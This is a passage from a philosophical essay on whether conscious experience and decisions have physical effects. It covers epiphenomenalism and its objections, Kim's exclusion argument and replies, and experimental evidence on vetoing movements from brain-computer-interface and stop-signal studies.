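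They would rather rely on experiments with living people and animals. For example, if a brain mechanism for making such trade-offs responded differently to stimuli that people perceived consciously and unconsciously, that would be evidence about the function of the brain processes that accompany consciousness. Classical epiphenomenalists could accept this evidence, because they already think that those processes affect behaviour.

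### Why do harmful things hurt?

William James raised a version of the evolutionary objection that is harder to answer. We generally enjoy what helps us, such as eating when hungry, and dislike what harms us, such as burning a hand. If pleasure and pain influence behaviour, natural selection can explain this match, because animals that enjoyed burns would have died out. If feelings have no effects, an animal that felt delight whenever it burned itself could still pull its paw away and live as long as any other, so selection could not have favoured animals that felt pain instead.

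Kent (2016), in *Quanta and Qualia*, extends the point from pleasure and pain to everything we are aware of. If consciousness had no effects, we could escape from a tiger just as well while aware of nothing, or only of some physical quantity in our kneecaps. Yet our experiences are full of information that matters for survival.

Robinson answers James by distinguishing the brain's sensory systems from its reward system, which makes an animal more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. Both affect behaviour, so selection can ensure that they work well together and that food, for example, activates the reward system. He then proposes that "pleasure" means whatever conscious effect the reward system has when it encourages repetition. On this definition, useful activities must generally be pleasant.

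The answer explains why useful activities activate the reward system, but it is less convincing about why that activation feels good. If the reward system had produced what we now know as agony, Robinson's definition would require us to call that agony "pleasure", so the definition doesn't explain why the system doesn't produce agony. Kent admits, however, that theories on which consciousness affects matter may do no better. If someone wrote down laws by which feelings influence the brain, then swapped pain and pleasure throughout, the laws would seem to work equally well. James's objection is serious, but other dualists may have to answer it too.

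### Could epiphenomenalists know their own minds?

We usually judge what other people feel from what they do, which seems impossible if feelings have no effect on behaviour. Jackson replied that someone who reads a football result in one newspaper can infer that another has printed it too, although neither report caused the other. Similarly, we can infer from a person's cries that their brain is in a certain state, and from that state that they are in pain. But this works only if we already know from our own case that such brain states come with pain, and the self-stultification objection is that epiphenomenalists can't know this.

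Strøm-Hansen sets out the charge in a form that Robinson gave it:

1. A report that I am having a certain experience can express knowledge only if the experience helps to cause the report.
2. According to epiphenomenalism, experiences don't help to cause reports of them.
3. So, according to epiphenomenalism, such reports can't express knowledge.

If this objection is right, it also undermines the case for epiphenomenalism. Mary's report that she has learned what red is like would not express knowledge, so it could not support dualism. Nobody could report from experience that injuries are followed by pain, so there would be no evidence that brain events cause experiences. Epiphenomenalism would therefore imply that its supporters have no reason to believe it. Reports of vetoes would have the same problem, because Libet's students would have said that they had felt an urge and suppressed it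 whether or not they had felt anything.

Epiphenomenalists can't reject the second step, because it states their own view, so they have to reject the first. In *Knowing epiphenomena*, Robinson (2006) argues that knowledge of our own minds differs from knowledge of external things. I know there is a penguin in the bathtub only if the penguin helped cause my belief, for instance because I saw it. It doesn't follow that my knowledge of my own pain works the same way.

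Robinson also argued that the causal requirement would lead to an infinite regress. I could know about one mental event only if it caused a second, about the second only if it caused a third, and so on. Strøm-Hansen, who defends Robinson's overall position, rightly rejects this argument. A pain can cause a belief that I am in pain, and that belief can be knowledge even if I never form a further belief about it.

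Robinson's main reply compares two accounts of how someone comes to say "I'm in terrible pain":

| View | Sequence of events |
|---|---|
| Interactionism | Brain event A causes the pain. The pain causes brain event B, which causes brain event C, which leads to the words. |
| Epiphenomenalism | Brain event A causes both the pain and brain event B. B causes C, which leads to the words. |

On both accounts, B directly causes C, and we can't tell from C whether the pain played a part earlier. Robinson suggests that if the words express knowledge on the interactionist account, they do so because C would not have occurred unless the pain had just occurred. This is equally true on the epiphenomenalist account, since A produces both the pain and C. The first step of the charge would then be false, because an experience doesn't have to cause a report for the report to be reliable evidence of it.

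A sailor can know from a falling barometer that a storm is coming, even though the storm does not cause the barometer to fall and the two only share a common cause. But the sailor, or someone the sailor trusts, has seen storms follow falling barometers before. It is less clear how epiphenomenalists could have checked that their reports accompany their experiences, since any record of such a check would itself be a physical report.

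Dwayne Moore (2012) raised three objections to Robinson's solution, including that a report would match the experience only by luck. Strøm-Hansen argues that all three fail. De Brigard (2014), in *Self-Stultification Objection*, notes that Robinson often argues that rival theories are in no better position, and tries to shift the burden of proof back to Robinson.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reply, which starts from how children learn words for sensations. A child hears adults say "red" in front of tomatoes and fire engines, and the child's brain links the word to the brain events that those objects cause. The same brain events also cause a certain sensation. When they occur again, they produce that sensation and lead the child to say "red", so the report is correct. This account explains how people can apply the word consistently, but not how they know what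 the sensation itself is like, because a child who saw tomatoes as we see grass would learn to say "red" in the same way.

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, and that this acquaintance justifies their beliefs about those experiences without any causal link. On his view, when I believe that I am in pain, the pain is part of the belief. A zombie counterpart of mine would say the same words but have no pain to be acquainted with, so it would lack my justification.

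Chalmers's reply is plausible for someone attending to a pain right now, but it is less useful for defending what people say and write. The words "I am directly acquainted with my pain" have physical causes, and on the epiphenomenalist view those causes would have produced the same words in the zombie. Chalmers can say that I know something the zombie doesn't, but that knowledge has no influence on what I tell anyone. To trust each other's reports, epiphenomenalists also need Robinson's reply, which depends on a reliable link between brain events and experiences.

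### Would zombies talk about experience?

Brownstein (2025) argues in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia* that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if beings without experience talked as we do. He imagines an island whose people have all been zombies from birth and have never met anyone with experiences. If epiphenomenalism is true and the islanders are physically like us, they will still develop a language in which they describe colours and feelings, and will insist that their experience is continuous and has a single centre. Brownstein asks where this information could have come from.

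Brownstein argues that a world that never contained experience could produce the same talk as ours only if its particles had started out in an extremely special arrangement, a requirement physicists call fine-tuning. He thinks philosophers hide this problem when they imagine a zombie by taking a person and removing the experiences, because those experiences may have influenced how the person's particles came to be arranged. He concludes that experiences affect matter, and suggests that they influence which of the outcomes allowed by quantum mechanics occurs. The standard rule for calculating quantum probabilities would then not be exactly right.

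Brownstein considers the reply that the information was already in the brain, because brain states correspond to experiences. He answers that this doesn't explain how the information got there. But an epiphenomenalist can give at least the outline of an explanation. An animal benefits from keeping track of what it perceives and telling others about it. A brain that monitored its own processing of colour might well report "I see red" and be unable to say much more about what that involves. If so, evolution and learning could produce talk about experience without any special starting arrangement.

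Nobody has explained all such talk this way, and philosophers' puzzlement about qualia is particularly hard to explain. Still, Brownstein's claim that zombies would be fine-tuned assumes that ordinary brain processes wouldn't produce such talk. Evidence that quantum probabilities change in the presence of experience would support him and refute the strong version of closure that epiphenomenalists need.

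Even if zombies would talk about experience as we do, epiphenomenalists have to explain why what we say is true. Our claims to have experiences have the same physical causes as the zombies' claims, yet ours are true and theirs are false. On the epiphenomenalist view, the only difference is that laws connect our brain states to experiences.

### Pauen's objection

In 2006 the philosopher Michael Pauen asked how epiphenomenalists could have evidence for these laws. Since they think that experiences aren't physical, they have to accept that there could be a world with the same physical laws as ours but no laws linking brain events to experiences. They would therefore need evidence that we don't live in such a world.

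To find a law, people have to compare cases over time, for example by remembering that one kind of brain activity came with pain both yesterday and last week. Memories depend on physical traces in the brain, and written records are physical too. If experiences have no physical effects, the same traces and records would exist even if the earlier pains had never occurred or had felt different. Pauen's objection holds even if Chalmers is right that people always know what they are experiencing now.

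Alexander Staudacher replied that this is like asking someone to prove that they are not a brain in a vat. Nobody can do that, yet we know about tables and chairs, and physicists don't have to settle the question before they start work. He added that one could raise similar doubts about interactionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a parallel for physicalists, in which an experience might be a neural property combined with a phase of the Moon, while memories depend on the neural property alone. Physicalists could never find evidence against this, and we don't expect them to.

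Staudacher is right that epiphenomenalists don't have to rule out every strange possibility, but they are in a worse position than someone who believes in tables. We can say that tables help explain why we see and remember them. Epiphenomenalists can't say that past pains help explain anyone's memories of pain, because on their view brain events explain the memories completely. They can still reasonably argue that the simplest hypothesis is that experiences have always matched brain states as they seem to now. But they have to rely on simplicity alone, while someone who believes in tables can also appeal to the effects tables have.

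Pauen's version of the self-stultification objection is therefore the most damaging objection to classical epiphenomenalism. Robinson's reply shows that a report of an experience can be knowledge even if the experience didn't cause it, provided that brain events and experiences reliably go together. Pauen objects that epiphenomenalism removes the best evidence that they do. This doesn't prove epiphenomenalism false, but it gives anyone who accepts the closure argument a reason to give up dualism. They can then keep causal closure and still hold that past pains help to explain why people remember them.

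## How a conscious decision could have physical effects

Conscious decisions could lack physical effects even if dualism is false. Many physicalists think that mental properties depend entirely on the brain but are not identical to neural properties. Kim argued that mental properties would then have no effects, so the email writer's decision to stop would have none, as classical epiphenomenalists claim.

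### Kim's exclusion argument

People and octopuses can presumably both be in pain, although their nervous systems are very different. Two people who decide not to send an email probably don't have exactly the same neurons firing. Deciding not to send an email therefore seems to be a property that many neural states can share, and philosophers say that each of these states "realises" the decision. This is the usual reason for denying that the decision is identical to any one neural state.

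List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, sum up the resulting position, non-reductive physicalism, in three claims. Mental properties are not identical to physical properties, they supervene on physical properties, and they have causes and effects. Kim argues that the first two claims rule out the third. For the email writer, a simplified version of the argument goes like this:

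1. Suppose the decision to stop makes the finger stop.
2. By causal closure, something physical is sufficient to stop the finger. The obvious candidate is the neural state that realises the decision.
3. The decision supervenes on this neural state but is not identical to it.
4. If one property is sufficient for an effect, no other property that supervenes on it causes that effect (the exclusion principle).
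5. So the decision does not make the finger stop, which contradicts the first step.

Fuller versions of the exclusion principle make an exception for double causation, as when two members of a firing squad hit the victim at the same time. But the decision and the neural state are not independent like the two shots, because the writer can't be in that neural state without deciding to stop. Treating them as two independent causes "seems absurd", in Kim's words in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*.

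A physicalist might answer that the event in the writer's brain is a decision and that it stops the finger. Kim asks whether the event's being a decision has anything to do with why the finger stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she sings has a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the note's pitch and loudness. Non-reductive physicalists have to explain why the mental properties of a brain event aren't as irrelevant to its effects as the word's meaning is to the breaking of the glass.

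Some philosophers object that, by the same reasoning, biological and geological properties would have no effects. Others reply that we shouldn't take those effects for granted either. Even if we are confident that decisions have effects, we still need to explain how they do in order to answer the argument.

### If the decision is a neural event

Identity theorists reject the third step. They hold that the conscious decision is a neural event, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. The neural event stops the finger, so the decision stops it. There is no second cause for the exclusion principle to rule out, and causal closure remains true.

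Identity theory faces a problem if human and octopus pain involve different neural properties, because pain then can't be identical to just one neural property. Identity theorists can say that the word "pain" covers several similar properties, one in humans and another in octopuses, but then pain is no longer a single natural kind. "Deciding to stop" might have to be divided even more finely, since people's brains differ from one another.

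Identifying each decision with a neural event isn't enough to show that the event has its effects because it is a decision. The philosopher Donald Davidson made this identification while denying that strict laws link mental and physical types, and critics objected that, on his view, decisions would have effects only through their physical properties. Suppose someone decides to turn on a light. If the brain event kept all its physical properties but were no longer a decision, the person would apparently still flip the switch. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer replied that the same test can be applied to the physical properties. If the event had different physical properties but were still a decision to turn on the light, the person would normally flip the switch too.

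Full identity theorists have a simpler reply to the critics. If being that decision and having that neural property are the same thing, one can't be present without the other, so the critics are imagining something impossible.

Identity theory is the most direct way to give experience itself physical effects, but only if the felt quality of deciding, as well as the process of selecting what to do, is identical to a neural process. Someone could accept that the selecting is neural and still think, as Jackson once did, that the feeling is something extra, in which case the feeling would have no effects. The theory therefore needs an answer to arguments like the one about Mary. Its ability to solve Kim's problem is only a modest reason to believe it.

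A milder proposal keeps the decision and the neural state distinct but holds that the decision's causal powers are some of the neural state's powers. If someone steps on your toe, both the person and their foot cause your pain, and we don't treat the two as rival causes. In the same way, the neural state could stop the finger from moving partly through powers that belong to the decision. This works well for mental properties that consist in what they do. It is less clear that the felt quality of a decision consists in causal powers, and if it doesn't, the proposal leaves the feeling with none.

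### Depending on the decision rather than its details

Other philosophers reject the exclusion principle. Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon that pecks only at red things. It sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, so the exclusion principle implies that its being red was not a cause. But the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet target too. Yablo argues that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes just enough detail to account for the effect. By this standard, the pigeon pecked because the target was red.

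List and Menzies turn this idea into a test. One property makes a difference to another if:

1. In relevantly similar situations where the first is present, the second is present too.
2. In relevantly similar situations where the first is absent, the second is absent too.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any normal dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. Taking exactly 150 mg fails the second condition, because 200 mg would also have worked. Taking more than 50 mg fails the first, because 100 mg would not have been enough. Taking at least 150 mg meets both conditions, so it made the difference.

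Their main example comes from research on monkeys by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes plans to reach for particular targets. Using these recordings, a computer program predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, where guessing would give 12.5%. Average firing rates encoded the monkeys' plans. Many sequences of firing by individual neurons produce the same average, so many exact firing patterns can realise the same intention. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, one of these patterns realises that intention, and the monkey reaches.

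| Candidate cause | If it is present | If it had been absent | Makes a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intention to reach for the fruit | The monkey reaches | The monkey would not have made this reach | Yes |
| The exact firing pattern | The monkey reaches | A slightly different pattern would have realised the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached | No |

The exact firing pattern is sufficient for the reach but fails the test. List and Menzies conclude that the intention, rather than the exact pattern, is the cause, which reverses Kim's result. The same reasoning applies to a veto. If one neuron in the email writer's brain had fired a millisecond later, the writer would still have decided to stop, and the finger would still have stopped. On this account, the decision stops the finger because the outcome depends on the decision and not on its exact neural details.

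This result depends on how the brain works. If only one exact firing pattern would have stopped the finger, that pattern would make a difference, and the decision might not. List and Menzies therefore think we have to settle questions of exclusion separately for each causal system. They also prove that a decision and the neural state that realises it can both make a difference, but only if the effect would have disappeared whenever a slightly different neural state realised the decision.

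Kim would object that causes produce their effects, and that production is more than a pattern of dependence. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained production properly. If production only means that the cause reliably guarantees the effect, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to get pregnant. This is a good objection to that definition, but Kim could accept it and look for a better definition. Jäger's *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* raises two further objections to List and Menzies's account. It also uses Yablo's work to develop an alternative theory that casts doubt on their claim that the exclusion principle is false for difference-making.

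Comparing the intention with an exact firing pattern also rather favors the intention. The average firing rate is a neural property too, and it may pass the test just as well. List and Menzies can accept this because their test allows two causes here, but the monkey's reach would then depend on a neural property as much as on the intention.

Their account also doesn't settle whether the feeling of deciding has effects. Low pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. To avoid counting the barometer's fall as a cause of the storm, they rule out inferring that without the fall there would have been no low pressure, and therefore no storm. Epiphenomenalists think the stopping process causes the feeling of deciding, much as low pressure causes the barometer to fall, so they can use the same rule to deny that the feeling makes a difference. The test supports the claim that a decision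 realised by a neural state has effects, but it doesn't establish whether neural states realise feelings or only cause them.

### Changing the decision to change the outcome

According to the interventionist theory that James Woodward set out in 2003, one thing causes another if some suitable manipulation of the first would change the second. The manipulation must affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. If researchers gave one group of patients both a new drug and better nursing, a difference in recovery wouldn't show that the drug worked.

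Suppose a colleague tells the email writer, just in time, that the boss has resigned and wants honest feedback. The writer decides to send the message after all, and the finger comes down. Changing the decision changed the outcome, so it seems that the decision not to send would have stopped the finger.

Baumgartner argues in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* that Woodward's theory rules this out. The colleague's news also changed the neural state that realised the decision, and that state has its own influence on the finger. Since the decision supervenes on the neural state, nobody could change the decision without changing the neural state. Any manipulation of the decision is therefore like the trial with the better nursing. Baumgartner concludes that a supervening property can't cause the effects of its physical basis, and that this argument needs weaker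 premises than the traditional one.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments make mistaken assumptions about cases involving supervenience. Woodward would relax the rule so that someone can count as manipulating a decision while also changing the neural state that realises it. Baumgartner answers that the relaxed theory either doesn't apply to mental causes of physical effects or makes claims about such causes meaningless.

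Suppose a school wins a prize because its pupils' average mark is above 70. The average is relevant to the prize even though nobody can change it without changing at least one pupil's mark. It would be unreasonable to demand an experiment that raises the average while every mark stays the same. Woodward's relaxed rule correctly lets the average count as a cause without such an experiment, and the rule is also right about decisions if they are related to neural states as averages are to marks.

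However, an average is nothing more than the marks and the arithmetic, while physicalists and dualists disagree about whether an experience is anything more than the neural state. If a law of nature adds the experience to the neural state, the colleague's news changed two distinct things at once, and Baumgartner's complaint is fair. Relaxing the rule in that case would let any by-product count as a cause if it could never occur without the real cause.

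### If the decision is not physical

Interactionist dualists accept that the decision is something more than brain activity and say that it stops the finger by changing what the brain does. The classic objection, which Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia put to Descartes in 1643, is that bodies move when something pushes them, and a soul with no size or position can't touch anything. This objection is much weaker now that physicists recognise causes that don't push.

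A later objection is that a soul would have to add energy to the brain, violating conservation of energy. This objection is harder to make precise than it looks. C. D. Broad suggested that the mind might redistribute the brain's energy without changing the total. E. J. Lowe and Sophie Gibb have proposed forms of dualism in which the mind neither adds nor redistributes energy, and both have appealed to Libet's work for support.

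The conflict with causal closure is more serious. The main evidence for closure is that scientists have found the causes of a great many physical events, including events in nerve cells, without ever needing a non-physical mental cause. These explanations still have gaps, but their success so far gives little reason to expect that a soul will fill them. An interactionist who accepted closure could only make the decision a second sufficient cause of an event that already had a physical one, so the decision would make no difference to whether the event happened.

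Some interactionists appeal to quantum mechanics because it gives only probabilities for some events, which might leave room for the mind to affect them. The physicist Henry Stapp, for example, argues that the physical world has causal gaps and that the mind fills them. Suppose that, given the state of the writer's brain, a certain nerve cell has a 50% chance of releasing a chemical signal that would stop the finger. The writer's decision might then settle whether the cell releases it.

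Suppose many people are in the same physical situation and 80% of them decide to stop. If their decisions control the cell, it will release the signal 80% of the time, and the physical prediction of 50% will be wrong. The proposal would then be testable, but it would contradict the stronger version of closure, which covers probabilities. The prediction would hold only if half of the people decided to stop, however good their reasons were. Physical conditions would then fix how often people make each decision, and the mind could determine only which people stop. Indeterminacy therefore leaves interactionists with the same conflict unless decisions happen to match the physical probabilities.

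In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) cite several such ideas to support the view that consciousness could have causal power. One is Karl Popper and John Eccles's idea that the mind acts through indeterminacy at synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Libet's conscious mental field was another attempt to explain how experience might influence neurons.

Georgiev (2023), in *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world*, also appeals to quantum physics, but his view is not dualist. He first considers a brain that obeys classical physics and produces a mind distinct from itself. The equations that predict the brain's future contain only physical quantities. Let Φ₁(t) be the state of the brain at time *t* if it produces experiences, and Φ₂(t) its state if it produces none. Both start from the same physical state and follow the same equations, so:

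Φ₁(t) − Φ₂(t) = 0

The experiences therefore make no difference to the brain or, by the same reasoning, to the rest of the world. This is the problem that causal closure creates for a mind that is only a product of the brain.

Georgiev's solution is to identify the mind with the brain's quantum state, which he distinguishes from the brain that scientists can observe. The quantum process that stops the finger is then also a conscious choice. The mind's ability to have effects comes from this identification rather than from quantum indeterminacy, since identifying the mind with a classical brain state would give it effects too. Georgiev objects that the classical version leaves no room for free will. In the quantum version, the choice isn't fixed in advance. That matters to people who think free will requires it, but it isn't needed to answer Kim.

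### Experience as the inner nature of matter

Physicists describe an electron's charge by what it does, such as repelling other electrons, but not what it is apart from its effects. Russellian monists, named after Bertrand Russell, suggest that the things physicists describe also have an inner nature, and that experience, or something from which experience arises, is part of it. On this view, an experience isn't an extra event alongside the brain process, and measuring the process from outside wouldn't reveal the experience.

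On this view, the brain process that neuroscientists describe stops the finger, and the conscious decision is the inner nature of that process. A physical explanation can be complete without competing with one that cites the experience, because both refer to the same process. Causal closure holds provided that "physical" covers the inner nature of physical things as well as their measurable behaviour.

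*The causal efficacy of consciousness* (Ukachoke, 2026) covers this approach and related "dual-aspect" theories, and reports a standard objection that if the physical aspect is already sufficient for the effect, it is hard to see what the experiential aspect adds. Russellian monists can reply that this objection treats the two aspects as separate parts. On their view, without an inner nature nothing would have a charge or make up a neuron, so nothing would stop the finger from moving.

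The Russellian monist reply gives experience a role in causation, but perhaps not the role people wanted. Suppose a brain process physically identical to the writer's could have a different inner nature, and feel like relief instead of restraint. The finger would still stop. The process needs some inner nature, but the physical description doesn't explain why it needs this one. Russellian monists also have to explain how the inner natures of countless particles combine into a single person's decision. If they can, experience has effects, but its particular quality may still not explain why the finger stopped rather than moved.

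### A model with two sets of laws

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, try to give consciousness a causal role without adding a non-physical force. They distinguish between describing how a system's physical states develop from earlier ones (the "physical stance") and describing which parts of the system someone could change in order to change others (the "causal stance"). For example, an equation linking force, mass and acceleration doesn't show which is the cause, but people change an object's acceleration by applying a force and can't easily do the reverse.

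Ohmura and Kuniyoshi infer that physicists are committed to physical states determining later physical states, but not to causal closure, since closure is a claim about causes. A mental cause described in the causal stance then needn't conflict with physics. But a model in the causal stance still needs a higher-level cause that can change without automatically changing its effect. Their "dual-laws model" is meant to provide one, and it works in four steps:

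1. Groups of neurons form networks, and each network acts as a function that turns an input into an output.
2. An "index sequence" selects some of these networks and puts them in order. This sets an equation for the networks to satisfy.
3. The system measures the error, which is how far the selected networks are from satisfying the equation.
4. Feedback adjusts the neurons and synapses in those networks until the error disappears.

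For example, the equation might require two networks to give the same result whichever is applied first. Suppose one network doubles a number and the other adds 3. Starting from 5, doubling first gives 13 and adding first gives 16, so the error is 3. If feedback gradually lowers the second network's addition from 3 to 0, both orders give 10 and the error disappears. A different index sequence would set a different equation and change the neurons differently.

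Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, explain how this could avoid Baumgartner's objection. What a network does supervenes on its neurons, so nobody can change what it does without changing them. But the index sequence does not supervene on the neurons in the networks it selects. Someone could swap two entries in the sequence without changing any of those neurons at that moment, and the neurons would change only later, through feedback. In a veto, the decision to stop might be a new sequence, and feedback would then adjust the neurons until the movement stopped.

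The dual-laws model describes a real but ordinary higher-level cause. Turning a thermostat down doesn't directly change the temperature of the room, but the new setting causes the room to cool. That setting is still a physical state of the thermostat. The sequence in the model also has a physical basis, because other neural circuits modify it and physical states represent it. Kim could repeat the exclusion argument with those states in place of the neurons in the selected networks. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say that their model falls outside Kim's argument and doesn't challenge it.

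The link with consciousness is weaker still. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi propose that consciousness requires this kind of feedback and that, once it arises, it shifts attention by changing the index sequence. They assume this influence in the text, but their equations do not include it. In the equations, the next sequence depends only on the present sequence and the state of the circuits that update it. No term represents consciousness or the activity of the selected networks with which they associate it.

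They also take no position on felt qualities in themselves. Since they accept that physical states determine all later physical states, a classical epiphenomenalist could accept every equation in the model and still say that feelings are by-products. The model shows how one level of organisation in the brain could control another. If the model is correct, the physical basis of a decision has effects, but this doesn't settle whether the experience does too.

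### Experiences as sources of information

Ukachoke addresses felt qualities directly, using the example of hot water spilling on someone's foot. As with the hot stove, the leg starts to pull back too soon for the pain to be the cause. Afterwards, the person might look for the injury or plan how to avoid another accident. Ukachoke thinks signals without any feeling could in principle produce this behaviour too.

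But the person also remembers the pain, compares it with other pains and reports that it burned. The argument that the pain influences these activities has three steps:

1. To remember or report what a pain is like, the brain needs information about what it is like.
2. Under normal conditions, the brain does not produce this information unless the pain occurs.
3. The content of the memory or report varies with the character of the pain, so that a burning pain leads to a report of burning and a stabbing pain to a report of stabbing.

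Ukachoke concludes that the experience has effects only by supplying information. Neurons do all the mechanical work and the experience exerts no force, but without that information the neurons would not produce those memories and reports. Ukachoke compares this to a written instruction, which can affect what a reader does without exerting any force.

Epiphenomenalists can accept that the pain, the memory and the report are connected in this way, and say that the information comes from the brain process that also causes the pain. The comparison with written instructions doesn't count against this reply, because ink on paper or light from a screen carries the information to the reader, and both have physical effects.

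Ukachoke replies that a pain with no effects couldn't cause anyone to be aware of it, so it couldn't be the pain that people feel. This assumes that feeling a pain is a later event that the pain helps to cause. Epiphenomenalists can say that having the pain and feeling it are the same event, and that this event has no effects. They still face the self-stultification objection, but Ukachoke's reply isn't a separate reason to reject their view.

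Ukachoke also considers the possibility that a pain is identical to the information about it, and that this information is physical. The pain would then have effects for the same reason as in identity theory. Ukachoke finds this the simplest option but does not insist on it, and says that the conclusion holds whatever experiences turn out to be. That seems too strong, because if an experience is not identical to the information about it, the argument shows only that memories and reports depend on a brain process that comes with the experience, not that they depend on the experience itself.

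Even if the argument worked, it would not show that a conscious veto controls movement. Ukachoke says the argument does not establish that a conscious decision directly causes a motor action. The feeling of deciding to stop might help the email writer remember the decision and tell a friend about it, but it might have done nothing to stop the finger.

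## Whether there is time to stop an action

To hold back consciously, the email writer must still be able to stop the finger after the brain has begun to prepare the click and after becoming aware of the urge. Libet's evidence on both points was weak. The subjects who held still at a set time had probably never intended to flex, and the 100 ms window for a veto depends on two uncertain numbers.

### A duel with a computer

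A better test would be to tell people to stop while an RP is under way. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues did this in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2016), using a brain-computer interface, a program that analyses a person's EEG in real time. Ten people played a game that *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) describes as a "duel" with the computer.

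Each player faced a light on a screen and could press a button on the floor with one foot whenever they liked. They won a point if they pressed it while the light was green and lost a point if they pressed it after the computer had turned the light red. Electrodes on the calf showed when the muscle became active.

The game had three stages. In the first, the light turned red at random times, and the team used the recordings to train the program to recognise the brain activity that comes before a press. In the second and third, the program monitored the EEG continuously and turned the light red when it predicted a press.

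| Outcome | Stage 1 | Stages 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Player pressed while the light was green | about two thirds | about one third |
| Player pressed after the light turned red | very rare | about 20% |
| Leg muscle became active, but the player did not press | very rare | about 15% |
| Light turned red and the player showed no sign of moving | about one third | about one third |

When the light turned red more than about 200 ms before the muscle would have become active, players hardly ever moved, although the RP had begun more than a second before movement. When it turned red later, they usually started to move. The change was gradual, and the limit probably varies from one movement to the next.

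The trials without movement are hard to interpret, because the program may have wrongly predicted a press. The team therefore made two checks. First, on 40% of trials in the later stages, the program recorded its prediction but left the light green. Many of these predictions came more than 200 ms before the player moved. When the light did turn red, players almost never moved more than 200 ms afterwards, so they had presumably cancelled those movements. Second, the team looked for a drop in certain brain rhythms that accompanies preparation for movement and has a different source in the brain from the RP. They found it in the later-stage trials without movement, but not when the light had turned red at random in the first stage. At least some of the later-stage trials without movement were therefore probably real cancellations.

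This is good evidence that an RP does not commit a person to moving. Most of the silent predictions came close to the start of the movement, so the program was often detecting the last part of the RP rather than its beginning. That hardly weakens the result, since people who can stop late can presumably stop earlier too.

### Does obeying a red light count as a veto?

Lüder Deecke, who helped to discover the RP, and Surjo Soekadar objected that the players' movements were not properly self-initiated, because the coloured lights and a set time window influenced them. Reimer (2022) writes in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?* that the point of no return could therefore be different for truly spontaneous movements. The objection is a reason to distrust the exact figure of 200 ms, but not the finding that players cancelled movements.

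Reimer also points out that the players stopped in response to a computer's signal, whereas Libet's students suppressed their urges spontaneously. A player who obeys the red light stops a movement that is being prepared, which is a veto in the sense used here, but not intentional inhibition, because the signal is external. The players had decided before the game to obey the light, so they didn't need to find a reason to stop in the last fraction of a second. An email writer who suddenly remembers that the boss decides on promotions has to think of the reason as well as stop. The duel shows that people can stop after the RP begins, but not that they can stop after they become aware of an urge, because the stop signals depended on brain activity and not on what players were aware of.

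Reimer mainly objects to how the team described stopping. They compared the brain activity that leads to a movement to a row of falling dominoes, from which the person might still remove one. Reimer thinks this repeats Libet's mistake of treating people as separate from their own brains. Suppose you are about to throw a banana peel into a bin, notice that the bin has no bag, and hold still. On Reimer's account, you have changed your intention from throwing to holding still, rather than intervened in your brain, and the brain signals for stopping have overtaken those for throwing. This seems a better description, and it fits Velmans's view that a person's unconscious processing is part of the person. But the new intention still has to take effect in time and, as Reimer says, your hand may release the peel anyway.

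The term "point of no return" is also slightly misleading, because in about 15% of trials players stopped after their leg muscle had become active but before they pressed the button. The 200 ms limit is therefore the last moment when the red light could prevent all muscle activity, and players could sometimes avoid the press even later. Similarly, the email writer's finger can twitch without sending the email, as long as it doesn't click.

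### How long stopping takes

Researchers usually study stopping with the stop-signal task, in which a person responds as quickly as possible to a "go" cue. On a minority of trials, a stop signal follows shortly afterwards, and the person tries not to respond. The experimenters adjust the delay between the cue and the signal so that people stop about half the time.

A successful stop leaves no response to time, so researchers infer how long it took by treating the trial as a race. The go cue starts a process that leads to a key press, and the stop signal starts a process that cancels it. Whichever finishes first determines what happens. Jana, Hannah and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping*, first tested ten people, who took an average of 470 ms to press a key after the go cue. The stop signal came an average of 237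 ms after that cue. As people stopped about half the time, the stopping process must have finished at roughly the time of a typical key press:

470 − 237 = 233 ms

The team's own calculation gave a stopping time of 216 ms.

Recordings from the hand showed that on 53% of successful stops, the muscle that would have pressed the key had already become active, but the activity died away without a key press. It began to fall an average of 152 ms after the stop signal, well before the estimated stopping time of 216 ms. Jana and colleagues think the estimate is longer because it includes a delay between muscle activity and the key press. In a second experiment with 32 people, the muscle became active on 49% of successful stops, and its activity began to fall after 146 ms.

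These small bursts were larger when the stop signal came later, as one would expect if people had started a full response and then cancelled it, rather than made a weak response that would have failed anyway. *Partial response electromyography as a marker of action stopping* describes similar bursts without a button press. In *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, people could still stop after they had begun to change the force they applied to a sensor, provided the force hadn't fallen below a certain level.

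Jana and colleagues also used EEG and magnetic stimulation of the brain to work out what happens between the signal and the stop.

| Approximate time after the stop signal | Event |
|---|---|
| 120 ms | Certain rhythms increase over the right frontal part of the brain |
| 140 ms | The brain suppresses the motor system broadly, including muscles that the task doesn't involve |
| 160 ms | Activity falls in the muscle that was about to respond |
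| 220 ms | Stopping time inferred from key presses |

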